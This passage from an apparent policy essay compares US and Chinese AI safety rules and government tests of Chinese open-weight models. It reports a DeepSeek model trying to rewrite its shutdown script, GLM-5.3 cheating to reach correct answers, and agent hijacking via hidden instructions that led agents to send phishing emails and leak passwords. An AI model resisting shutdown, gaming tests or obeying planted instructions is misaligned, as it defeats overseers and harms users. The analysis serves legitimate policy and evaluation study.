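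Only Congress or the courts could override the California and New York laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws. There is no sign that Congress had passed such a law by early December 2026, so California's law appears to remain in force, and New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

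Both laws already allow a limited kind of mutual recognition. State officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then meet the state requirement by following the federal rule. Neither law has a similar provision for foreign rules.

### DeepSeek and the dispute over Chinese models

The federal government has also restricted a Chinese developer directly. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the department did not publish it until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

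The order's reasons have little to do with harmful use. The news site Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes warnings that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese authorities could obtain what federal employees type, and that the models may contain malware. None of these warnings concerns whether the models would help someone build a weapon, so improving their refusals would not answer the department's objections.

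The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. That seems to include an American product that runs the downloaded weights on American servers, even though it need not send any data to China. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects agencies to have trouble tracking these products down. Agencies can ask for exceptions. The order doesn't apply to national security systems, but a separate measure recorded by AGORA bars DeepSeek from those run by the intelligence agencies. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

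Officials considered going further in the summer, after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. They accused the company of *distilling* Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on Fable 5's outputs. Moonshot denied it. Lambert thought the timing made it likely that Fable 5 did not influence K3, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, Bot Mutiny reports.

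The measures under discussion in the summer included using emergency economic powers to limit dealings in Chinese models, and warnings from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. A group of 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but called for action against distillation by companies in authoritarian states and for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

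Just Security argues that every capable model, whether or not its developer is Chinese, should have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before entering the American market. It says China could hardly object, because China makes developers show that their models meet its content rules before offering them to the public. That comparison works for hosted chatbots but not for open weights, which the Chinese requirement doesn't cover.

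Opponents say such tests would be pointless for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy himself describes a case in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus for a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy does not report whether the answer was accurate.

He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is only partly convincing, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples and close a customer's account. His argument would be stronger if the tests measured what a model can do without its refusals. If it still could not help make poliovirus, that result would remain relevant after people downloaded the model.

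The opponents also object that nobody can enforce a ban once the weights are public. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, expects that law-abiding American companies would lose access while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that these companies are all subject to American law. His answer seems right for a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it is less persuasive for a small model that a criminal can copy from a friend and run on a home computer.

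MacCarthy concedes that the US cannot easily enforce its laws on foreign servers and says it would need China's help. He thinks making market access depend on safety tests would give China a reason to cooperate.

### The two sets of rules side by side

The table lists the rules that specifically concern AI. It includes ordinary criminal law only where the US has few other rules, though both countries punish fraud and hacking whatever tools people use. "States" means California and, from January 2027, New York.

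| Harm | Country | Do the rules cover it? | Are they binding? | Who must comply | How they show compliance | Does the duty reach downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | China | Yes, in detail | Yes | Public services | Keyword lists, question tests and filing | No, though trained refusals carry over |
| | US | Only in federal purchases | Yes, by contract | Federal vendors | Documents about the model | Only if a vendor supplies them to an agency |
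| Sexual content involving children | China | Yes, as obscenity | Yes | Public services | Question tests and filing | No |
| | US | Yes, in criminal law | Yes | Anyone who makes, shares or possesses it | No routine proof | It binds the user but not the developer |
| Fraud | China | Only as other illegal content | Yes | Public services | Question tests and filing | No |
| | US | Yes, in criminal law | Yes | Anyone who commits it | No routine proof | It binds the user but not the developer |
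| Cyberattack | China | In draft export rules | Mostly not yet | Exporters, if adopted | Export licences, if adopted | Partly, but most open releases would get automatic licences |
| | US | Yes | Federal tests no, state laws yes | Large frontier developers, under state law | Classified tests, published frameworks | State duties cover the release but not later changes by users |
| Biological and chemical weapons | China | In guidance | No | Nobody | No set method | No, though any data filtering carries over |
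| | US | Yes, in the states | Yes | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports | The release, but not later changes by users |
| Loss of control | China | In guidance | No | Nobody | No set method | No |
| | US | Yes, in the states | Yes | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports | The release, but not later changes by users |

The US and China both forbid sexual content involving children and punish fraud. MacCarthy notes that their police already cooperate against child abuse networks and against scam centres that target Americans. This cooperation helps catch offenders but doesn't require developers in either country to build any particular safeguard.

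The state laws and China's Framework 2.0 also both cover weapons and loss of control. The Framework is voluntary, while the state laws are binding but let each company choose its own protections. Developers in both countries would therefore have to do something new under a shared rule on pathogens, even though neither government would have to address a new harm.

The US tests models' hacking abilities, while China's draft rules would control the export of certain hacking tools. The two governments would struggle to share a test because the American one is classified, so a Chinese laboratory could not repeat it.

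American and Chinese rules conflict outright over political speech. A model that refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could suit Chinese regulators but would probably fail the American requirement that models sold to government agencies be truthful. The Chinese test examines a model's unfiltered answers, so a company serving both markets may need two sets of weights rather than one model with a political filter around it.

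In other areas, only one country has a rule. China's list of 31 risks omits weapons and hacking, while American law sets no general rules on a private chatbot's political answers. Neither country requires developers to show that a model still refuses the same requests after fine-tuning.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models differs from both because it gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, including open-weight ones, it covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. EU officials can judge whether the developers of these models have adequate protections.

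## Theory: how a rule turns into a safeguard

A developer that has to meet a harmful-use standard can limit its safeguards to what the standard's test measures, apply the strictest country's rule everywhere, or make a different version for each market. It can also weaken its safeguards because it fears that rivals will not keep theirs. Its choice depends mainly on costs, what customers will tolerate, and what officials check.

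### Building to the test

If a company wants to pass the test as cheaply as possible, and officials check only what the test measures, the company will build the safeguards that raise its score and neglect the rest.

If officials mainly want documents, that is mainly what developers will give them. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined 1,394 description pages on Hugging Face that refer to the EU's AI Act. On 1,128 of them, the reference was a short statement that named who was responsible for complying but didn't explain how they complied. This count doesn't prove that the publishers built no safeguards, because they can comply without mentioning the Act.

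It also matters which company has to pass. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The developer invests in safety first, then the specialist adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

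A rule can backfire in this model. In an example with invented numbers, each company earns $1 million per unit of safety in the final product, and adding *x* units costs it *x*² million. With no rule, each adds half a unit, so the product has one unit of safety and each company makes $0.75 million. The government then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8 units. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.8 to stay in business. The developer then makes $0.8 million, more than before, but the product is less safe than it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable safety minimums for both companies avoid this and can make both better off.

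*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find the backfiring effect in a model where several firms compete and each bargains with the developer over fees. In that model, minimum standards raise safety, but strict ones cut profits and may drive the developer out of the market. The developer may still invest too little in safety because the other firms keep part of the benefit.

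Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. The problem is probably worse for pathogens, since most victims would not be customers of either company. It is probably worse for open-weight models too, because a developer that gives its model away earns no fee from the firms that benefit from its safety work.

### One product for every market

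Companies sometimes follow one government's rules all over the world because one product is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect*, after the EU's habit of setting rules that foreign companies adopt without any treaty (Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*). In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for it:

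- The government controls access to a large market that companies can't afford to leave.
- It has the expertise and institutions to write and enforce rules.
- It chooses to make those rules strict.
- The rules cover something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers rather than capital.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make separate versions.

The last condition matters most. A company will keep to one version of its product if making and running a second would cost more than applying the strict rule to everyone. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) argues that for AI, the cost of a second version depends on how early in development the two versions have to split, or "fork".

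Creating a separate version of a product for one market is cheap if the versions diverge late in development. Tesla, for example, met a European rule by limiting its driver-assistance system there through a software update. If the versions diverge early, for example because they need different training data, the company may have to train a second model from the start. It also has to work out which users get which version, but Siegmann and Anderljung expect this to be cheap, since checking an IP address may be enough.

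The same reasoning applies to safeguards. An output filter lets a company split its product by country late in development, because the company can turn the filter on for users in one country and off for everyone else. Making separate versions costs more with refusal training, and the most with data filtering. A rule that companies can satisfy with an output filter is therefore unlikely to change the safeguards that users in other countries get, but one that requires data filtering could change the model for everyone.

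Bradford observes that technology companies have not adopted China's stricter speech rules worldwide, because their customers elsewhere would find them unacceptable. Siegmann and Anderljung add that many companies already make separate products for China. They see one way a "Beijing effect" could occur, through Chinese companies' own exports. Open-weight models are such an export, and a company that has changed its weights to pass the Chinese test may not bother to make a second set for users abroad.

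The effect also requires both rules to demand the same kind of behaviour, one more strictly than the other. If China required a model to refuse 95% of questions about pathogens and the US required 99%, a model built for the US would satisfy both. The two countries' rules on political speech conflict outright, so no single model can satisfy both.

Critics doubt that the EU's AI Act has had much of this influence. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that few countries have copied it, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, regards it as one of several approaches that governments can learn from. But CEPA's finding is about laws, and a company can change its product worldwide even if no other government changes its law.

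### A version for each market

Making separate versions works well for many content harms, because whether an answer is forbidden depends on where the reader is. A chatbot filter that blocks a political answer in Shanghai but not in Chicago satisfies the Chinese regulator without restricting American users. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese officials and companies still see AI safety largely as a matter of practical tasks such as filing models and complying with content rules. A filter for the Chinese market takes care of much of that.

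Some harmful content crosses borders easily. People can send sexual images of children between the US and China in seconds, for example, so a filter that worked in only one market would do little good.

Capability harms are harder to contain because they depend on the knowledge stored in the model. An attacker blocked by one country's filter can use the same model on a foreign service or download it, and a virus made with its help could spread to people in either country. To prevent this, either the protection has to be in the weights, or every service has to have a filter and nobody can publish the weights.

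### Weakening protections to keep up with rivals

A company may also drop a safeguard because a competitor doesn't have it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which companies match each other's cuts and all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same competitive positions as before.

Governments can reason the same way. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, warned in June 2026 that overregulation could end the US's lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this kind of argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects.

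The first assumption is that a lead will last. Abiri notes that on one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the US had about ten times as much computing power for AI. Leads shrink as methods get cheaper, developers publish models, and researchers change jobs. Even so, a lead of a few months can be useful, and the American order on early testing relies on such a lead to give defenders a head start.

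The second assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri replies that good regulation can be quick. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and the median review time for a new drug in the US fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms. But these figures compare one kind of regulation with another, not with no regulation. One of his own examples supports the assumption, because the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. That is as long as the low end of Sacks's estimate of the American lead.

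The third is that being first improves security more than the missing safeguards reduce it. Abiri argues that rivals soon acquire the same capabilities, and that everyone is then exposed to cyberattacks, easier access to biological weapons and, eventually, systems that no one controls. I think this is his best argument, at least for capability harms, because an American lead would not protect Americans from a pathogen made with an American model.

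Abiri finds similar but narrower thinking in Beijing. When Chinese officials finalised their 2023 rules, they dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept the content rules, filing and security assessments. Rivalry may therefore weaken some protections and leave others intact, depending on the government's priorities.

The usual reply to Abiri is that restraint by one country or company only moves users to another model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes versions of this argument to Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen. Users do have alternatives. The Wire China reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard. In Abiri's view, the narrow gap between models makes a lead less valuable, but it also makes it easier for users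 to switch.

How many would leave depends on the safeguard. A programmer might switch if a model kept refusing to analyse malicious code, as Hugging Face's staff did. Few would switch because a developer had made its refusals harder to remove, unless that also made the model worse or harder to adapt. But an attacker would look for whichever capable model had the weakest protection. This gives developers a reason to act together, but it doesn't show that any of them should drop a safeguard.

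Fudenberg and Koh work out when two rival firms would restrain themselves without a government making them. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

In an example with invented numbers, profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 4% if both limit their pace to that of safety research. Both would do better by holding back if racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than about 6% a year, but they might still race. In the model, a race is the only stable outcome when the risk is low. When it is high, restraint is stable and racing is not. In between, either can persist, because a firm that expects its rival to race gains nothing by slowing down alone.

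Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh's model is about speed, but the same point probably applies to safeguards. If so, open-weight models have an advantage, because a rival or a foreign government can download them and test their protections.

Some experimental evidence also supports the mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponents had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players in a game risk much less than a company does, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the mechanism is in the industry.

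### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer has $10 million to spend on safeguards against questions about making pathogens, and spends any money left over on making the model more capable. It can choose from four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Cost | Harmful requests that get through on the hosted service | Harmful requests that get through after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
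| Output filter | $1 million | 10% | 100%, because the attacker runs the model without it |
| Refusal training | $2 million | 20% | 100% |
| Tamper-resistant training, added to refusal training | $3 million more | 20% | 50% |
| Data filtering | $6 million | 30% | 30% |

All four safeguards would cost $12 million, which is over budget. For simplicity, we assume that each safeguard stops the same share of what the others miss as it would stop on its own. A filter and refusal training together therefore let through 10% of 20%, or 2%.

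The government can set either of two rules. Under the *service rule*, no more than 5% of harmful requests may get through on the hosted service. Under the *weights rule*, no more than 40% may get through after testers have fine-tuned the model with a stated attack budget. The developer chooses the cheapest combination of safeguards that meets the rule.

| Situation | What the developer builds | Cost | Gets through on the service | Gets through after fine-tuning |
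|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service rule alone | Filter and refusal training | $3 million | 2% | 100% |
| Weights rule alone | Data filtering | $6 million | 30% | 30% |
| Both rules, weights kept private | Filter and data filtering | $7 million | 3% | 30% |
| Both rules, weights released and no hosted service | Data filtering | $6 million | No service | 30% |

If only the service rule applies, the developer spends little and the service looks very safe, but no protection in the weights survives fine-tuning. If only the weights rule applies, the developer has no reason to add even a cheap filter to the service, which then lets through far more harmful use than it needs to.

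Complying with both rules costs $7 million, less than the $9 million the two separate solutions would cost, because data filtering helps with both tests. The developer drops refusal training, which it no longer needs. If it then releases the weights and closes its service, the service rule no longer applies and it drops the filter too. Someone who downloads the model gets answers to 30% of harmful requests without altering the model. Refusal training would cut that to 6% for another $2 million, which the developer can afford, but neither rule requires it.

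The result depends on the pass mark. If the weights rule allowed 50% instead of 40%, the developer could pass with refusal training and tamper-resistant training for $5 million, and would not filter its data. So two governments that agreed to test the weights would still have to agree on the pass mark and attack budget, because a small change in either could lead developers to build a different safeguard.

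### Predictions that evidence could refute

If these mechanisms explain what developers do, four things should follow:

1. Where the rules test only hosted services, released weights should have refusals that are cheap to remove. Testers would refute this if they regularly needed a large attack budget to remove them.
2. Models should refuse most reliably on the subjects that their home government tests. Chinese models should therefore refuse forbidden political questions more reliably than questions about pathogens. Equal results on both would count against this.
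3. Protections that a company can switch on by country should differ between markets, while protections added in training should mostly be the same everywhere. It would count against this if companies often trained separate models for each country, or applied one country's political filter to everyone.
4. Developers should be more likely to weaken a safeguard when a close rival lacks it and customers notice the cost, especially if they are behind. If companies kept or strengthened such safeguards as rivals caught up, the prediction would be wrong.

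A failed prediction would not show which assumption was wrong. If Chinese models reliably refused to answer questions about pathogens, the reason could be that developers were worried about their reputation or that officials were privately giving them instructions.

### What the theory leaves out

Reputation can lead a company to do more than the rules require. Bradford notes that some companies could afford to make separate versions but keep one high standard, to avoid giving some customers the impression that they get less protection than others. Reputation may increasingly affect Chinese developers. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

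Liability could have a similar effect if courts made developers pay for harm done with their models. It would work best where a victim could trace the harm to one model, which is difficult once people have altered and republished the weights.

Staff may also refuse to build or release something they think is dangerous, even if it would pass every test. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that employee activism makes it riskier for an AI company to apply lower standards in some countries. In the worked example, a few determined engineers might be enough to get the extra $2 million spent on refusal training.

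Finally, the example treats a safeguard as a one-time cost, but filters use computing power on every query. A developer that is short of chips may find it cheaper to publish its weights and let others run the model than to host and monitor it for users worldwide. The chip shortage could then influence which safeguards reach users more than any rule does.

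## Government and academic tests of released models

Published tests show that Chinese models repeat official political positions more often than American models do, and more readily help with hacking and sensitive biology. Safeguards built around China's content rules might well produce these results. But so could smaller safety budgets in China, or testers running American models with their filters on and Chinese models without any.

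Most of the evidence comes from outsiders, because Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests in private.

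### DeepSeek's models in 2025

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its first large comparison on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some private.

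In one test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures measure how well the models' refusals withstand a jailbreak, not how often the models refuse the same requests without one.

CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account, to carry out a task. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an incoming message. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and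 Cost Concerns* reports that agents running on V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while those running on the leading American model sent none.

The user is the victim in hijacking, unlike in the misuse that most harmful-use standards address. None of the pass marks in China's national standard covers hijacking, so a chatbot could pass the Chinese test and still be easy to hijack.

### Political answers in different languages

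For the political part of the evaluation, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models.

V3.1 echoed misleading party positions more often in Chinese (12% of answers) than in English (5%), compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

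CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI asked questions in four languages and calculated the average share of party talking points each model agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

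One possible cause is that Chinese developers prepare mainly for tests in Chinese. Another is that Chinese-language text, much of it written under censorship, contains more of the official positions, and any model trained on it would reproduce them. The low American scores are evidence against the second explanation, since American models also learn from Chinese text, though perhaps from a different selection of it.

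The DeepSeek results support Webster's observation that Chinese models have some political discipline in their weights. TechRepublic notes that the political patterns also appeared when the model ran locally, without DeepSeek's hosted service.

The results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that the same model weights can behave differently in markets that use different languages. A company that trained its model to follow official positions mainly in Chinese could satisfy Chinese regulators with little effect on people who use the model in Arabic or Spanish. The separation would be incomplete, because many people outside China also write in Chinese and the model still agreed with 7% of the talking points in English.

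CAISI calls these results a measure of censorship, but it counted answers that agreed with official Chinese positions. The Chinese standard tests whether a model refuses forbidden questions and avoids forbidden content, which a model could do without repeating those positions. For example, a model that declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would repeat no talking points, so it might get a low score from CAISI despite being heavily censored.

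### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a Chinese model's safeguards in more detail. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its findings a month later. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

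CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as someone hosting the model privately would. For comparison, it tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus with the filters that ordinary customers get. It also tested two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without filters.

| Test | What CAISI did | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious hacking requests | Sent 30 requests, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most of them either way |
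| Building exploits | Set 10 long tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology | Asked a private set of questions, with and without a jailbreak | Answered more often than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones |
| Hijacking with public attacks | Tried 31 known attacks on an agent | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Used software to search for new attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones |

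The 30 hacking requests covered planning attacks, writing malicious code, sabotage and evading security software. CAISI gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. For the jailbreak test, CAISI staff tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and reported the one that worked best against each model. An AI grader judged whether each answer fully complied with the request.

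Graders also counted how many relevant terms each answer contained, since a model can appear to comply without giving useful information. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone who got past a refusal might have received a vaguer answer than the model could give.

A test of thirty requests can show a large difference between models but not a small one. If a model complied with three of them, its measured compliance rate would be 10%, but the true rate for similar requests could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

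For the second test, CAISI took 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and asks it to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it, up to a limit of 300, and found that GLM-5.2 never refused.

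Ten tasks are again a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. All ten also involved the same piece of software, so they are weak evidence of how GLM-5.2 would respond to a request to attack a power station, for example.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious. The model appears to respond more to the stated purpose of a request than to the task itself.

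That is not simply a defect, because defenders also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A standard that required models to refuse all exploit development would hinder defenders as well as attackers, unless it exempted users whose identity the developer had checked. Such an exemption is impossible with downloaded weights.

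The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A wrong account of how to grow a virus would count the same as an accurate one. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2's refusals are weaker than those of the American models, but not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

The first hijacking test used a simulated office with emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI combined these three attack routes with four attacker goals, such as making the agent carry out a harmful task. For each model, it chose the best of the 31 attacks on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another, so that the result would not depend on luck in the first set. The tailored attacks covered only one goal and one route, with five runs for each model.

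CAISI tested GLM-5.2 using only prompts and did not test copies modified to remove its refusals, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. None of the tests in this section measures tamper resistance, which requires experiments that alter the weights.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On July 23, 2026, a week after Kimi K3's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. The institutes did not report a refusal rate or any results on biology or political speech.

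They do give figures for the model's capability. Kimi K3 scored 32% across all 41 ExploitBench tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, whereas the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

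The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. A real attack would be harder in some ways, because the simulation had no staff or security software defending the network and no penalty for setting off alarms.

These tests ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This makes the comparison of abilities fairer, but the results cannot show whether those safeguards would have stopped the same attacks.

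The institutes first published their results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they presumably tested a hosted copy of Kimi K3. They say only that the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. If that copy had Moonshot's own filters on, a lack of filters cannot explain why the model went along with the attacks.

### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that the company planned to publish them about two weeks later, after safety assessments and work on stronger safeguards. Z.ai also said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users.

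In late September, Anthropic reported that those safeguards were still weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never succeeded against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Z.ai's. If it tested GLM-5.3 without filters, its comparison also has the same imbalance as CAISI's. Anthropic's results don't necessarily conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 held up fairly well against public jailbreaks, because the two teams tested different models with different requests and methods.

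Other testers focused on GLM-5.3's capabilities. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on September 17. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on October 30, finding that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, violated its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

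These results make GLM-5.3's weak safeguards more serious. Complying with a request for an exploit does little damage if the model can barely write one, but a model much better at hacking could help someone break into a real network.

### How well the results fit China's rules

The test results only partly fit the idea that Chinese developers build safeguards just to pass the national standard's tests. If they did, their models should be strictest on political and social content and weaker on weapons and hacking, which aren't named among the standard's 31 risks.

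| Subject | Does China's test cover it? | What testers found | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political positions | Yes | DeepSeek and Kimi models repeat official positions, especially in Chinese | Yes, though CAISI did not measure refusals |
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Not by name | GLM-5.2 refused most, even with a jailbreak | No |
| Building exploits | Not by name | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 went ahead | Yes |
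| Sensitive biology | Not by name | GLM-5.2 refused less than American models but more than other Chinese ones | Partly |

The second row is the hardest to explain by the rules alone. GLM-5.2 refuses requests that no pass mark in the standard specifically covers. Z.ai may have trained it to do this, or the model may have picked up those refusals in some other way. If it did train them, officials may have asked for them privately, or Z.ai may have wanted to reassure foreign customers.

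The refusals may also have come from American models. Axios's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. A distilled model could learn refusals as well as abilities from the original model's answers. If that happened here, American safeguards influenced a Chinese model without any agreement between the two governments.

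Differences between Chinese models suggest that company decisions also affect safeguards. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot work under the same national rules, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused more biology questions than the DeepSeek and Kimi models that CAISI tested alongside it, and was probably also harder to hijack.

None of these tests asked the same model both forbidden political questions and questions about pathogens, then compared how often it refused each. CAISI measured agreement with talking points in some models and compliance with biology requests in others. One model's 26% rate of agreement with talking points cannot be ranked against another's rate of answering biology questions.

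### Other explanations for the gap between countries

The largest problem with the comparison is probably that only the American models had filters. CAISI warned that Z.ai's own hosted service might give different results. When measuring ability, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals, which suggests that at least some of those refusals come from filters.

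In a Chinese test that Concordia AI reported in late November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down less often with the provider's filters (12% of trials) than without them (40%), according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test concerned loss of control, and filters might make a larger or smaller difference to how a model answers questions about pathogens.

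Whether CAISI's method is unfair depends on its purpose. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters but cannot do the same with Opus 4.8, so the comparison realistically shows what each model offers them. It is much less useful for judging whether Chinese rules lead companies to train weaker refusals, because it compares the Chinese companies' training alone with the American companies' training and filters combined.

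The centre running the tests also has an interest in the outcome. NIST says the centre's tasks include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices (Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*).

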